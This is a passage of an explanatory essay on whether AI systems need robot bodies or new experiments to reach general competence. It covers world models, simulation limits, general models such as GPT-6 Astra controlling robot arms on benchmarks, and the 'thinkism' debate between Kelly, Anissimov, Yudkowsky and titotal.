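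The hardest goal was to find a diamond in Minecraft, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions. Dreamer 4 found diamonds in 0.7% of 1,000 hour-long attempts. It made an iron pickaxe, an earlier milestone, in 29% of attempts, compared with 11% for an agent built on a model trained on images and text, which then learned to copy the players. An earlier version of Dreamer, described in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), practised in the game itself, and all of its trained agents found diamonds. Dreamer 4 shows that an agent can learn to find diamonds from recordings alone, although it rarely succeeds.

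Hafner and colleagues also asked a person to play inside the world models. The player completed 14 of 16 tasks in Dreamer 4, such as building a wall or riding a boat, but only 5 in the best earlier model, which tended to generate large structures after the player had placed a few blocks. Dreamer 4 predicted the effects of actions nearly as well when trained with key presses for only 100 of the 2,541 hours of gameplay as when trained with key presses for all of them. V-JEPA 2 likewise needed only a little robot data after training on a great deal of ordinary video.

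Minecraft is much easier to predict than a kitchen because its blocks follow fixed rules. Hafner and colleagues say that models such as Genie 3, which learn from more varied video, still struggle with the precise physics of objects. They also trained their own model on robot recordings, and people could steer a simulated arm to pick things up or flip over a bowl. The generated video looked right, but video can look right without being accurate enough to teach a physical arm the same tasks.

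Google DeepMind announced a successor, Genie 4, on 27 October 2026. According to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model that can simulate humans*, it simulates physics better, generates sound and keeps a scene consistent for up to two minutes, double its predecessor's limit. This seems to conflict with the few minutes Google claimed for Genie 3, unless the comparison is with Genie 3's one-minute visual memory. The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio* reports an experiment in which a Gemini model broke robot tasks into steps and Genie 4 simulated them, as a rehearsal for the real world. It also reports that details can still drift in longer simulations.

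### Errors that more computing can fix, and facts it can't supply

Simulated physics is least reliable for flexible objects and rapidly changing contacts, according to the RAI Institute, a robotics research organisation. Contact is hard to simulate because small errors in position cause large errors in force. If a hard surface pushes back with 100 newtons for every millimetre that something presses into it, an error of a tenth of a millimetre changes the force by 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a bag of sugar.

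Friction causes a different problem. To keep a 200-gram cup from slipping between two fingers, a robot must press with each finger with a force of at least *mg*/(2μ), where *m* is the cup's mass, *g* is the strength of gravity, and μ measures how well the fingers grip. The minimum is about 2 newtons if the cup is dry and μ is 0.5, and 3.3 newtons if the cup is wet and μ is 0.3. A policy that has learned to press with 2.5 newtons will hold the dry cup but drop the wet one.

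Random variation, which worked well for ANYmal, is less help here. A policy that has to succeed even when μ is 0.2 will press with 4.9 newtons, which might crush a paper cup. A walking robot can often lift its feet higher than necessary without causing problems, but a hand may have very little room between gripping too loosely and too tightly. A policy that detects when the cup starts to slip and tightens the grip would do better, but the simulator would then have to model the start of a slip accurately.

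Soft materials and fluids are hard to simulate because it takes so many numbers to describe their state. Six numbers fix the position and orientation of a rigid block, while a crumpled towel may need thousands. Physicists have good equations for flowing water, but to solve them a computer has to divide the water into small cells. Halving the width of the cells gives eight times as many and usually requires time steps half as long, so the computation increases sixteenfold. Errors of this kind arise only because the simulation is too coarse, so faster computers and better methods will reduce them.

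No amount of computing can supply a fact that nobody has measured. If a new material's coefficient of friction, μ, is unknown, engineers can run a billion simulated trials with values between 0.2 and 0.8, but the results will depend on the range they chose and not on the material. The trials therefore give no information about μ, or, in the notation used earlier for text, I(μ; simulated trials) = 0. Someone has to drag a sample of the material across a surface and measure the force, which can be done without a robot.

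Simulations get wear wrong partly because they are too coarse and partly because they lack facts about the particular robot. Engineers know that rubber wears down and could simulate it in more detail, but the state of one fingertip depends on everything it has touched. Physical robots also fail in ways that have little to do with their policies, as when ANYmal's shoe detached.

A robot can learn in simulation how to discover facts about the physical world that the simulator lacks. ANYmal's controller had practised with many levels of simulated friction, so it could estimate the friction of the slippery platform as it walked. Lampinen's network similarly learned from recordings how to experiment.

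### Levine's sporks

Real robot data is expensive, so roboticists also use substitutes such as simulation, videos of people and recordings of people using hand-held grippers. In his essay "Sporks of AGI", Levine compares these substitutes to a spork, which combines a spoon and a fork but isn't very good as either. He accepts that they can supplement real robot data, but argues that they can't replace it.

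Levine argues that simulation becomes less useful as models improve. A simulation helps only where it overlaps with the robot's real situation and the model treats the two alike, but a more capable model is better at distinguishing the two. It might learn to grip lightly in scenes with the clean edges of computer graphics, but not in scenes that look real. Engineers can hide the differences, for instance by removing details from the images, but the model then loses information it could have used, which Levine compares to lobotomising it.

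ANYmal's controller learned entirely in simulation and worked on the mountain. Much as Levine describes, the researchers had hidden differences between the simulated and real worlds from the model, which also removed some information. The controller received height measurements instead of camera images, and a height map of a simulated slope can look much like one of a real slope, especially after the researchers have added noise. Miki and colleagues acknowledge that the map leaves out detail that could reveal the ground's material and texture. Losing that detail mattered little for walking because the robot could feel the ground with its feet.

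The terrain results therefore show that substitutes are sometimes enough, but they don't refute Levine's prediction about more capable models that work directly from images. Manipulation is a better test of that prediction, because an object's appearance often indicates whether it is soft, slippery or fragile.

The evidence from manipulation is mixed. *Imitating What Works* (2026) took the movements of objects from videos of people and used simulation to find which grasps would let a robot carry out each movement. Physical robots then performed precise tasks without training on any robot data, and did so much more reliably than with a program that chose any stable grasp. That program is a fairly weak baseline, so beating it does not show that the method matches training on robot data. *Imitation Learning with Precisely Labeled Human Demonstrations* (2025) made that comparison, but only in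 simulation. Policies that learned from people using a hand-held gripper reached 88.1% of the performance of policies that learned from robot demonstrations, and adding the human demonstrations to the robot ones improved performance. This fits Levine's view that substitutes work best as a supplement.

Neither result tests his main prediction, that substitutes will help less as models get better. To test it, researchers would have to train models of increasing ability on the same mixture of real and substitute data. One of Levine's readers proposed a similar test, raising the share of synthetic data to see whether performance falls, but suspected that simulations might improve fast enough that models still couldn't distinguish them from reality. Another pointed out that a single language model handles many languages and applies what it learns in one to the others, although it can obviously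 tell them apart. This is a good objection because it means a model can distinguish two kinds of data and still use what they have in common.

A third reader thought the essay was close to a tautology, since the best thing to practise is always the thing itself, and said the useful question is how much real data a robot needs. Tennis players develop most of their skill in drills before they adjust to real opponents. Similarly, the RAI Institute says simulation works best for a robotics model's early training, after which engineers refine the model on data that closely match the robot and its task. Levine told the podcast Automated that the next phase of robotics depends on collecting the right real-world data and improving robots through deployment. Even if he is right, his argument is about how to control robots well, and other people's robots could collect the data.

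## How well do general AI models control robots they were not built for?

In arguing for real robot data, Levine assumes that a capable robot needs a model trained on robots. In September 2026, researchers began connecting robot arms to GPT-6 Astra, the general OpenAI model that did very well on the ARC-AGI-3 games, and found that it could control them without having been trained on robots. Two months later, OpenAI broke up its separate robotics team, citing this discovery.

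### Why OpenAI reorganised its roboticists

According to *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, Fortune, 13 November 2026), OpenAI moved its robotics researchers into its main research team and its applied robotics and hardware staff into the larger organisation that also handles its products. OpenAI confirmed the moves but described them as a sign of commitment to robotics, not a retreat. It is still developing a humanoid robot, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, wants to unveil in 2027.

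According to a spokesperson, OpenAI's researchers had assumed at the start of the year that robotics should build on Sora, the company's video generator, because making realistic videos requires some implicit understanding of the physical world. They then found that they could apply general models such as Astra to robots directly. OpenAI also had financial reasons to simplify. It reportedly had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in its most recent quarter, and it had already dropped Sora to free up computing resources. The reorganisation is therefore better evidence of what OpenAI believes and can afford than of what its models can do.

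OpenAI had closed an earlier robotics team in 2020. That team had trained a model to unscramble a Rubik's Cube with a five-fingered robotic hand, using 13,000 years of cumulative experience. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team* (2021), the best version succeeded about 20% to 60% of the time and found ways to recover when the hand's fingers were tied together. OpenAI's co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said the company made enormous progress wherever it had plenty of data, but a lack of data was holding robotics back. He thought a robotics company would have continued the work, but that "there was some component missing" for reaching AGI.

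OpenAI gave up robotics partly because it expected to reach general competence faster without it, and six years later its general model could operate robots. This counts somewhat against the strong claim, which implies that a company taking this route would eventually stop making progress. But there is no controlled comparison, because nobody knows what OpenAI would have built if it had kept its robotics team.

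Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune he interprets OpenAI's decision to disband its robotics team as a sign that the company sees robotics as "no longer a special problem". On this view, controlling a robot is one more application of general intelligence, like writing software or doing legal work. Infobae's *OpenAI disolvió su equipo de robótica* (2026) reports that Shi still sees a place for small specialised models that run on the robot's own computer, because large language models are slow and require the robot to stay connected to a distant server.

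Russ Tedrake, an MIT professor who runs Walden Robotics, says robotics companies, unlike AI laboratories, already have robots working in places such as factories. The data from that work help the robots adapt to each task. Pete Florence, co-founder of Generalist, a startup that trains general models for robots, thinks it is unclear whether any current model will dominate robotics in the long run. Both men have a commercial interest in specialised robot models, just as OpenAI has one in general models. Tedrake's argument, like Levine's, is about controlling robots well, not about what general competence requires.

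### How a language model moves an arm

Researchers have used language models with robots for years, but other programs used to control the robots' movements. In SayCan, a Google system from April 2022, a language model broke a job like cleaning up a spill into steps, such as fetching a rag and going to the spill. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* explains that Astra can instead specify the exact positions the gripper should move through.

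In a pilot study in *VICTR* (2026), Astra controlled a robot with two arms. It received a written instruction, live images from cameras on the robot's head and wrists, and measurements of the arms' current state. After reasoning about the scene, it sent a short series of changes in each gripper's position and orientation, such as 3 cm forward with a slight turn to the left. The robot carried out this series, which researchers call an action chunk, in one to three seconds. Astra then received new images and planned the next chunk.

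The main difficulty is that a general model takes much longer to reason than the robot takes to move. *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (unwire.hk, 2026) reports that in NVIDIA's tests, Astra took about 18.56 seconds on average to produce each response when controlling a robot directly. Specialised robot models respond in milliseconds. If a robot waited 18.56 seconds before every one to three seconds of movement, it would be moving only 5% to 14% of the time.

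Astra's slowness matters little when it is stacking blocks, because the blocks stay still while it computes its next action. But if a wet cup starts slipping out of a gripper, the robot has to tighten its grip within a fraction of a second. A model that chooses an action every 18 seconds would need another program to do this.

### NVIDIA's simulated kitchen-table test

In *Astranomy*, J. X. Yang, A. Khetan and S. Zhang of NVIDIA Research tested Astra on RoboLab-120, a set of 120 simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles objects. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* says the company built RoboLab because developers often test a robot model in the same simulated scenes they used to train it, so a high score may show only that the model has memorised those scenes. RoboLab makes it easy to create new tasks by placing objects in a scene and adding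 an instruction.

The researchers tried two ways of connecting Astra to the robot, both without fine-tuning it (training it further) on robot data. In the first, Direct Policy, Astra supplied the robot's movements itself. In the second, Agentic Policy, it worked inside a continuous session of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

| | Direct Policy | Agentic Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 66.3% | 74.8% |
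| Computing cost per successful task | $1.96 | $36.40 |

According to unwire.hk, the agentic method used 30.9 million tokens per success. If the cost per success is the total bill divided by the number of successes, 100 attempts cost about $130 with the direct method and $2,720 with the agentic one. The agentic method's 8.5 additional successes therefore cost about $2,590 more, or about $305 each. The direct method was evidently enough for most of what Astra could do on these tasks.

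News reports compared the 74.8% with 51.0% for the best specialised robot model. The 51.0% comes from RoboLab's public leaderboard, not from the same round of testing. In NVIDIA's evaluations, the robot models Cosmos3-Nano-Policy and π0.5 succeeded in 36.8% and 28.0% of attempts. Specialised models have been improving too. π0, an older model in the same series as π0.5, has a success rate of 5.0% on the leaderboard.

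By mid-November, language-model agents held the top two places on NVIDIA's leaderboard, which did not list Astra's result. The leaderboard also breaks down results by the kind of reasoning a task requires.

| Entry | Type | All tasks | Relational | Visual | Procedural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMP1 | Language-model agent | 86.0% | 86.2% | 81.1% | 89.3% |
| SenseNova-RoboRSI | Language-model agent | 57.1% | 55.5% | 50.1% | 54.1% |
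| Lakeside | Specialised robot model | 51.0% | 53.7% | 47.3% | 30.7% |
| π0.5 | Specialised robot model | 28.0% | 33.8% | 23.8% | 21.8% |

Relational tasks involve counting and spatial relationships, while visual tasks depend on properties such as colour and size. Procedural tasks require reasoning about actions, such as how to stack objects or turn them the right way up. AMP1's advantage over Lakeside is largest on the procedural tasks, even though one might expect robot training to help most there. But an agent can call on other programs to find objects or plan a grasp, so the language model may not be solely responsible for its score.

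NVIDIA reports that models rank in much the same order on RoboLab, a simulated benchmark, as on RoboArena, which uses physical robots. This is good evidence that RoboLab is useful for comparing robot models. It may be a worse guide to how a slow general model would perform on a physical robot, because a simulator can pause while the model computes its next action, whereas physical objects keep moving.

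### Good decisions and poor grasps

Astra's results on another simulated benchmark, RoboDojo, were much lower. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) reports an average success rate of 22.48%, still 3.14 percentage points higher than DM0.5, the best publicly listed robot policy. On some tasks Astra succeeded at least 20% of the time while every listed policy stayed below 5%, and on others the best policy reached at least 20% while Astra stayed below 5%.

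*Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*, from the newsletter Understanding Robots, examines this pattern. Some of RoboDojo's 42 tasks require precise movements, like inserting tubes into a rack, while others mostly require knowledge, like arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number. Astra did very well on the knowledge tasks but struggled with the precise ones. If all 42 tasks count equally, Astra's total lead over DM0.5 is about 132 percentage points. Adding two tasks on which DM0.5 scored 66% and Astra scored zero would have eliminated that lead.

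Because the ranking depends so heavily on the choice of tasks, it is poor evidence that Astra is a better robot controller than DM0.5. The results are more useful as evidence of what general training provides. In one task, for example, Astra had to pick the tile from its own collection that matched an opponent's play. A robot model trained on thousands of grasps may have learned nothing about the rules of a tile game, whereas a language model has been trained on text about many games and only has to move the right tile.

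Astra also moved the camera on one arm to get a better view when a tube in its other hand was in the way. Its instructions had included general advice to look for better views, so it did not discover the strategy unaided. It still had to recognise that the tube was blocking its view and work out where to put the camera, and it did this without a separately trained program for moving the arms.

The Galbot Team tested Astra more widely in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026). Their hybrid method paired Astra with π0.5, a specialised policy. Astra could correct π0.5's choice of target and move the gripper into a good starting position before π0.5 carried out the movement. The combination succeeded in 48% of attempts on a selection of RoboDojo tasks, a figure that isn't comparable with the 22.48% on the full set.

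The hybrid method also used fewer tokens. Over 50 attempts, it averaged 12.5 million per attempt, while direct control averaged about 22.6 million. With a multi-fingered robot hand, the hybrid method succeeded in five of ten trials, but Astra had trouble coordinating the fingers when it controlled them directly. The Galbot Team concluded that a model can make useful decisions about a task without being able to control a body reliably. *VICTR* similarly found that Astra had difficulty choosing a grasp to suit an object's shape and adjusting distances to avoid collisions.

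The same gap appeared when general models controlled a simulated humanoid. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) describes a test that the company Artificial Analysis released on 25 November 2026. Nine models wrote code to direct a virtual Unitree G1, the same kind of humanoid that had learned to run over complex terrain in *Hiking in the Wild*, while a separate controller kept the robot balanced. Each model had five practice runs per task and could save instructions for itself. It then made ten scored attempts in scenes with changed layouts and lighting.

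GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer version of the model, came first with 71.0 points out of 100, including partial credit. The original Astra scored 46.1. The newer version completed 61 of its 100 attempts and did very well at playing a toy piano and using an abacus. All nine models got full marks for finding their way through a warehouse. But no model put any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, they placed only five dishes in the rack. Whenever a model lifted a box onto a shelf, it pressed the box between the robot's palms without using the fingers.

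These failures partly support the claim that AI systems need robot bodies to become generally competent, because the models are weakest at contact and grip, which people rarely describe in words. *Large language models without grounding* found a similar weakness in older models' knowledge of movement. However, poor grasping could also result from slow responses, unsuitable control software or the lack of a sense of touch. For example, even if a model can specify how hard to squeeze a plate, it will drop the plate if it can't detect when its fingers have made contact. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) tests depth perception, learning from examples and touch within one framework, which could help separate these causes.

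### Better control software for physical arms

One experiment with physical robot arms shows how much can depend on the control software. Robocurve, which Y Combinator lists as a public benefit corporation that measures how well robots do real-world tasks, had Astra use the arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, Astra had to wait for another model response between commands. It then used tools built with Codex that let it adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once.

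| | Original controls | Modified controls |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Median time | 16.6 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Average computing cost per attempt | $164.34 | $12.72 |

Laurente-Ticong notes that the model was the same in both conditions, and the software could call it the same number of times in each. Ten attempts are few, but luck is unlikely to explain the whole difference. If the two sets of controls had been equally good, all five failures would have occurred with the original controls only about 1.6% of the time. Even so, ten successes out of ten are statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as 69%. Similarly, NVIDIA shows that a 90% success rate over 70 attempts could reflect a true rate anywhere from about 80% to 96%.

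Since the control software made such a difference, Astra's failures with one harness are weak evidence that it lacks the relevant physical knowledge, and its successes are hard to compare across studies. *JustRUA* (2026), a controlled study of Astra and robots, lists five other systems that connect a model to a robot, each with its own interface and its own way of processing camera images. The same model may therefore get quite different amounts of help in two studies.

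A success rate also may not show how quickly a robot works. Arkhangelskiy (2026), in *PhAIL*, criticises the usual practice of running at most 25 attempts and counting how many succeed before a time limit. His benchmark, which uses a physical Franka robot arm, instead plots the fraction of attempts that have succeeded by each moment. The curve for a robot that usually needs ten seconds would look very different from the curve for one that usually needs four minutes, even if both finish 90% of their attempts within five minutes.

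PhAIL then compares a robot's output with a person's. If a person could stand three bottles upright in 15 seconds, she could do it 240 times an hour. Astra's improved setup takes four minutes per attempt, so even if every attempt succeeded, it could do it only 15 times an hour, about 6% of her output. PhAIL tests robots on moving items from one bin to another because its makers expect robots to be adopted first for work that repeats hundreds or thousands of times a day. They initially tested four vision-language-action models, networks trained on images, language and robot movements to output robot commands.

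Speed matters less for judging general competence than for running a warehouse, because someone who takes four minutes to stand up three bottles has still worked out how to do it. But many physical tasks, such as catching something or walking without support, can't be done slowly, and a learner that acts too slowly could not collect useful experience by trying them.

### Whose experience do robot models learn from?

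Specialised robot models also learn a lot from people's experience. According to *JustRUA*, vision-language-action models start from networks already trained on images and text, then learn to control robots from large robot datasets. People produce much of this data by teleoperation, steering a robot from a distance while a computer records the camera images and movements. The person decides what the robot should attempt, picks a suitable grasp and corrects mistakes, and the model learns to imitate the recorded movements.

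A teleoperated robot has a body and takes real actions, but it is very different from a robot that explores, because the person steering it supplies the curiosity and most of the judgement. It resembles the passenger kitten in Held and Hein's carousel experiment, which saw the world move without controlling the movement. If training on recordings of teleoperated robots improved a system's performance, that would show that physical data are useful for physical work, but not that the system has to explore for itself.

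Tedrake's factory robots are a little closer to the strong claim because they can collect data as they work. They also run into things their designers did not expect. Understanding Robots describes a robot from the company Fauna Robotics that could walk on almost every surface but tripped on one high-friction carpet. The fall revealed a problem nobody had thought to simulate, and the staff then bought a lot of carpets. But people decided what the failure meant and what to try next, so the learning involved both the robot and the company.

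Astra's developers did not build it to control a particular robot, so its results count against the strong claim more than those of any specialised model. However, "no robot fine-tuning" means only that nobody retrained Astra for the tests. Its original training could still have included robot data, such as videos of robots, robot software, or public collections like Droid, which supplied V-JEPA 2's robot recordings. OpenAI also had a robotics team from 2024 until the reorganisation, so it could have collected such data itself.

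Astra's skill may also come from its spatial reasoning. When OpenAI released the model, it showed three-dimensional designs that Astra had made, including a house and a car transmission. According to Understanding Robots, this improvement in spatial reasoning led people to wonder whether Astra would be good at robotics. Thijs Simonian, an OpenAI robotics employee, gave it a cheap arm and some brushes and asked it to paint the Golden Gate Bridge from a picture, with impressive results after five tries. Placing a gear correctly in a design requires the same calculations of positions and angles as telling a gripper where to go.

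If that explanation is right, practice with design software improved physical control. That would support Brin's view that training on one kind of problem helps with others, and count against Spiegel's expectation that combining text, images and action leaves a system without coherent concepts. Researchers could test the explanation by training two similar models without robot data, only one of them on three-dimensional design work, and comparing them on RoboLab.

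Even if robot recordings turned out to be essential, the strong claim would need more support. The model would still have learned second-hand, from robots that people built and mostly steered. Astra's results are therefore evidence against the idea that a system must have its own robot before it can do anything useful with one, though its poor grasping shows that it is still far from general competence at physical work.

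### Would robot experience make a model better at reasoning?

RoboLab and RoboDojo measure whether general training helps a model control robots. The strong claim, that robot experience supplies something essential to general competence, needs evidence of transfer in the opposite direction. If the claim is true, a model that has had this experience should get better at unrelated tasks, such as planning a project or finding a flaw in an argument.

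A fair test would give two copies of the same model the same amount of further training. Both would keep training on text so that they didn't forget what they already knew. One would also train on robot recordings paired with the correct commands, and the other on the same recordings with the commands shuffled. Both would see the same objects and rooms, but only the first could learn what each action does. The difference between their scores on reasoning tests unrelated to robots would measure what the link between action and result contributed. If the strong claim is right, the first copy should score higher, probably by a margin that grows as the models get more robot data.

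That comparison uses recordings, so it doesn't test exploration. Researchers could test it with a design like the kitten carousel's. One copy of a model would control a physical robot and choose what to try, a second would only receive a recording of everything the first saw and did, and a third would explore in simulation. If the first copy became better at reasoning than the other two, that would be the best evidence yet that exploring with a physical body teaches something general. If all three did equally well, the recordings or the simulation would have been enough.

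The tests would also have to include different kinds of reasoning. A robot-trained model might get better at questions about whether a shelf will hold a heavy pot, which would be useful but unsurprising. An improvement in algebra or legal reasoning would be much stronger evidence that physical experience builds general abilities. Cost would matter too. If a million dollars of robot time raised reasoning scores by one point and the same amount spent on mathematical practice raised them by five, robots would help but would be a poor way to reach general competence.

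SIMA 2's lower scores in coding, mathematics and science are a poor substitute for this test because its training was virtual. A negative result from a small experiment would not be decisive, because supporters of the strong claim could argue that the benefits appear only after years of varied experience, as they do in children. That argument would become less convincing if increasing amounts of robot experience still made no difference. OpenAI is well placed to run the test because its roboticists and language-model researchers are now on the same team.

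## Can new knowledge come from thought alone, or are new experiments needed?

Even if robot experience didn't improve a model's reasoning, the model could still run out of facts to reason from. To judge whether progress needs new data, we need to know how much a very intelligent system could work out from existing observations, and who would have to make new ones if those weren't enough.

### Kelly's case against "thinkism"

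Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, wrote *Thinkism*, a 2008 post on his blog, The Technium, in response to people who expected the first smarter-than-human AI to transform the world almost at once. In one scenario he quotes, the AI solves protein folding within hours and emails orders to laboratories that make proteins. Two days later it receives proteins that assemble themselves into a tiny machine for building more advanced machines. Kelly thought this confused intelligence with work. He used "thinkism" to mean the belief that anyone who thinks cleverly enough about a problem can solve it.

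Kelly argues that an intelligence can't produce results without experiments. He says that no intelligence could find out how cells age just by reading and thinking about all the scientific literature, because scientists haven't yet collected the data that would show this. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Experiments on living things also take time, because thinking can't speed up a cell's metabolism.

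He restated the case in 2017 in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, while admitting that he could be wrong, and added that a simulation can run faster than the thing it simulates only by leaving something out. A complete simulation of every molecule in a human body, he argued, would run more slowly than the body. That is probably true, but few problems need a complete simulation. An astronomer can treat each planet as a single point and calculate centuries of its orbit in seconds, because the missing details barely affect the answer. It is harder to know which details to leave out, and for something as poorly understood as an ageing cell, finding out takes experiments.

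Kelly also says that AIs must be "embodied in the world" to be useful, but his examples show only that somebody has to run experiments. The AI in the scenario he criticises had laboratories to do its physical work. His objection about time is stronger. Two days may be enough to make and deliver some proteins, but not for the failed attempts that would normally come before a working machine.

### Anissimov's faster experiments

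Replying in *Think Twice* (2013), the futurist Michael Anissimov agrees that science needs experiments but disputes how many it needs and how long they have to take.

His first argument is that people often fail to use what they already have. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the technology to make hot-air balloons, he says, but the first historic flight was in 1783. People had lenses at least 2,700 years ago, yet more than two thousand years passed before anyone saw a cell through a microscope. A cleverer thinker might have invented the balloon or the microscope much earlier without any new facts, though someone would still have had to build and test it.

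He also argues that intelligent observers need surprisingly little information. In one study, half the participants recognised Napoleon in a picture of only 6 by 7 pixels, or about 168 bits. But singling out one person from a million takes only about 20 bits, and the participants already knew what Napoleon looked like. They could match the picture to a familiar face, but someone who had never seen Napoleon could not have learned much about his face from it.

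Anissimov then suggests ways to get experimental results sooner. Instead of dropping weights from a tower, for example, a scientist could drop a cell-sized grain of diamond inside a tiny vacuum chamber. Falling 55 metres takes about 3.3 seconds, while falling 55 thousandths of a millimetre takes about 3.3 thousandths of a second, so the scientist could do a thousand small drops in the time one tower drop takes. He also describes a machine that tests 1,536 compounds at once, using 23 billionths of a litre of each.

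Running experiments at the same time helps only if they don't depend on one another. If each of ten experiments takes a month and needs the result of the one before, a million laboratories will take ten months, the same as one laboratory. Anissimov suggests that scientists could build chemical networks that imitate a cell's processes but run faster. That might help, but they would first have to check that the imitation behaved like a cell, and that check could go no faster than the cell's own processes.

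### Three frames of a falling apple

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made a much bolder claim for thought in *That Alien Message* (2008), a story about a world where the average person has an IQ of 140 on our scale. Stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit per second. After about a month and a half, 4,194,304 bits have arrived, which turn out to be a single frame of something like a film. The next frame comes ten years later. From the first few frames, scientists work out how many dimensions the pictured world has and how objects move in it, and they predict the fifth frame almost exactly.

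Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near making full use of his observations. He claims that an ideally rational superintelligence watching through a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, "by the time it had seen the third frame of a falling apple".

He presumably chose three frames because two show only the apple's speed, while three also show how that speed is changing. If the apple's heights are *y*₁, *y*₂ and *y*₃ and the frames are Δ*t* seconds apart, its acceleration is about (*y*₃ − 2*y*₂ + *y*₁)/Δ*t*². At 30 frames per second, an apple falls about 1.1 centimetres further between the second and third frames than between the first and second, which a webcam could easily detect.

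In a 2023 essay, the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal argues that such a video would show the acceleration but not its cause. The camera could be aboard an accelerating spaceship, or the ground could exert the same pull on everything. Newton's explanation, that masses attract each other, requires an unseen object about 10²⁵ times heavier than the apple. A superintelligence that preferred simple explanations would have little reason to choose that one.

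A video of two apples falling side by side would make Newton's theory seem less plausible, because the apples would not visibly move towards each other. By Newton's formula, two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 2.7 trillionths of a newton. titotal estimates that a gentle breeze pushes an apple with about 0.02 newtons, roughly seven billion times as much. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in the eighteenth century, but he used a specially built balance, a ball weighing about 160 kilograms and an enclosure to keep out moving air.

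titotal also illustrated the essay with pictures of an apple and some grass that came from computer graphics. The software that made them included neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's, so a system that confidently inferred either from the pictures would have been wrong about the world they showed.

titotal took Yudkowsky to mean that the superintelligence would consider general relativity fairly likely. Yudkowsky's own wording is weaker, since he says only that it would be under consideration, perhaps behind Newton's theory. This is easier to defend. The mathematician Bernhard Riemann invented the geometry that general relativity uses before Einstein had a use for it, so thought can produce a theory before there is evidence for it. But a system that has general relativity on a long list of possibilities doesn't yet know that it is true.

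### What more computing cannot change

Suppose a scientist considers one theory three times as likely as another, so that the odds are 3 to 1. When she gets a new piece of data, she should multiply the odds by

P(data | first theory) / P(data | second theory).

If the theories predict all the existing data equally well, this ratio is 1, and the odds stay 3 to 1 however long she computes. Suppose she then runs an experiment and gets a result that had a probability of 0.1 under the first theory and 0.9 under the second. The new odds are 3 × 0.1/0.9, or 1 to 3, so she now favors the second theory.

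Yudkowsky accepts this limit, writing that a bit cannot convey information about a quantity it isn't correlated with. A reader's comment on Overcoming Bias gives the example of a video of a falling rock, which seems equally likely to come from humans or from any number of alien species, and so would reveal nothing about human psychology. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a reply to the debate about the apple, has a simpler example, in which someone says he has three siblings, the first male and the second female. No intelligence can work out the sex of the third from this. The two sides disagree about how often real observations are this uninformative.

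The calculation assumes that the scientist already knows what each theory predicts, but scientists often don't. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Mercury's orbit was turning by about a hundredth of a degree per century more than Newton's theory could explain. In 1915 Einstein worked out that general relativity predicts this extra turning. This result greatly raised the odds of his theory over Newton's without any new observation.

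Thought can also show that a theory is simpler than it looked. In Solomonoff induction, the ideal procedure Yudkowsky appeals to, each program that could have produced the data starts with a weight of 2^(−*L*), where *L* is its length in bits. A program ten bits shorter than another therefore starts 1,024 times as likely. But the wrong theory can be the simpler one. For example, "Everything accelerates downwards" is much shorter than a description of an unseen planet.

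General relativity also predicted that the sun's gravity would bend passing starlight by 1.75 arcseconds, a tiny angle that astronomers had not yet reliably measured. In 1919 they photographed stars near the sun during a solar eclipse to measure it. The theory let them work out where to look, but they needed the photographs to find out whether the prediction was correct.

Choosing the right experiment can greatly reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose a less careful scientist chooses an experiment whose result has a probability of 0.45 under the first theory and 0.55 under the second. One run of the earlier experiment provides as much evidence as nearly 90 runs of this one, measured by the average change in the logarithm of the odds. Anissimov's guess that a higher intelligence might need ten experiments where a lesser one needs a thousand is therefore plausible for some problems, though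 the higher intelligence would still have to run those ten.

### How much is left in the data people already have?

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold is probably the best example of a computer extracting new knowledge from old measurements. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Measuring one protein's shape in a laboratory can take months or years, but AlphaFold predicts it from the order of the amino acids. Nautilus' *Why Robots Still Can't Do Science* (2026) credits it with predicting the shape of any protein, although AlphaFold's predictions are much more reliable for some proteins than for others.

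The 2020 version of AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 measured structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive founded in 1971. It also compared the amino acid sequences of related proteins from many species. If amino acids at two places in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they are probably close together in the folded protein, because a change in one has to fit with the other. Biologists had collected many of these sequences for other reasons, long before anyone could fully use the information in them.

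AlphaFold partly supports both sides. In the scenario Kelly criticised in 2008, solving the protein folding problem took a superhuman AI. AlphaFold has no general intelligence, yet it learned to predict many natural proteins' shapes without running an experiment. It could do so only because other people had spent decades running experiments, so nobody could have trained it in 1971, however good their computers were.

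It is unclear how many other fields already have enough data to build a system like AlphaFold. Protein structures were unusually suitable because biologists kept them in one public archive and each prediction could be compared with a measured structure. Building such a system would be much harder in a field whose failed experiments stay in private notebooks.

Some fields, such as the mathematics that AlphaProof practised, need no measurements. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* says that people can verify ideas through computation alone in mathematics and physics, but not in biology. That is true of mathematics, but only of parts of physics. A physicist can calculate what a theory implies but may still need Kelly's collider to learn whether the theory is true.

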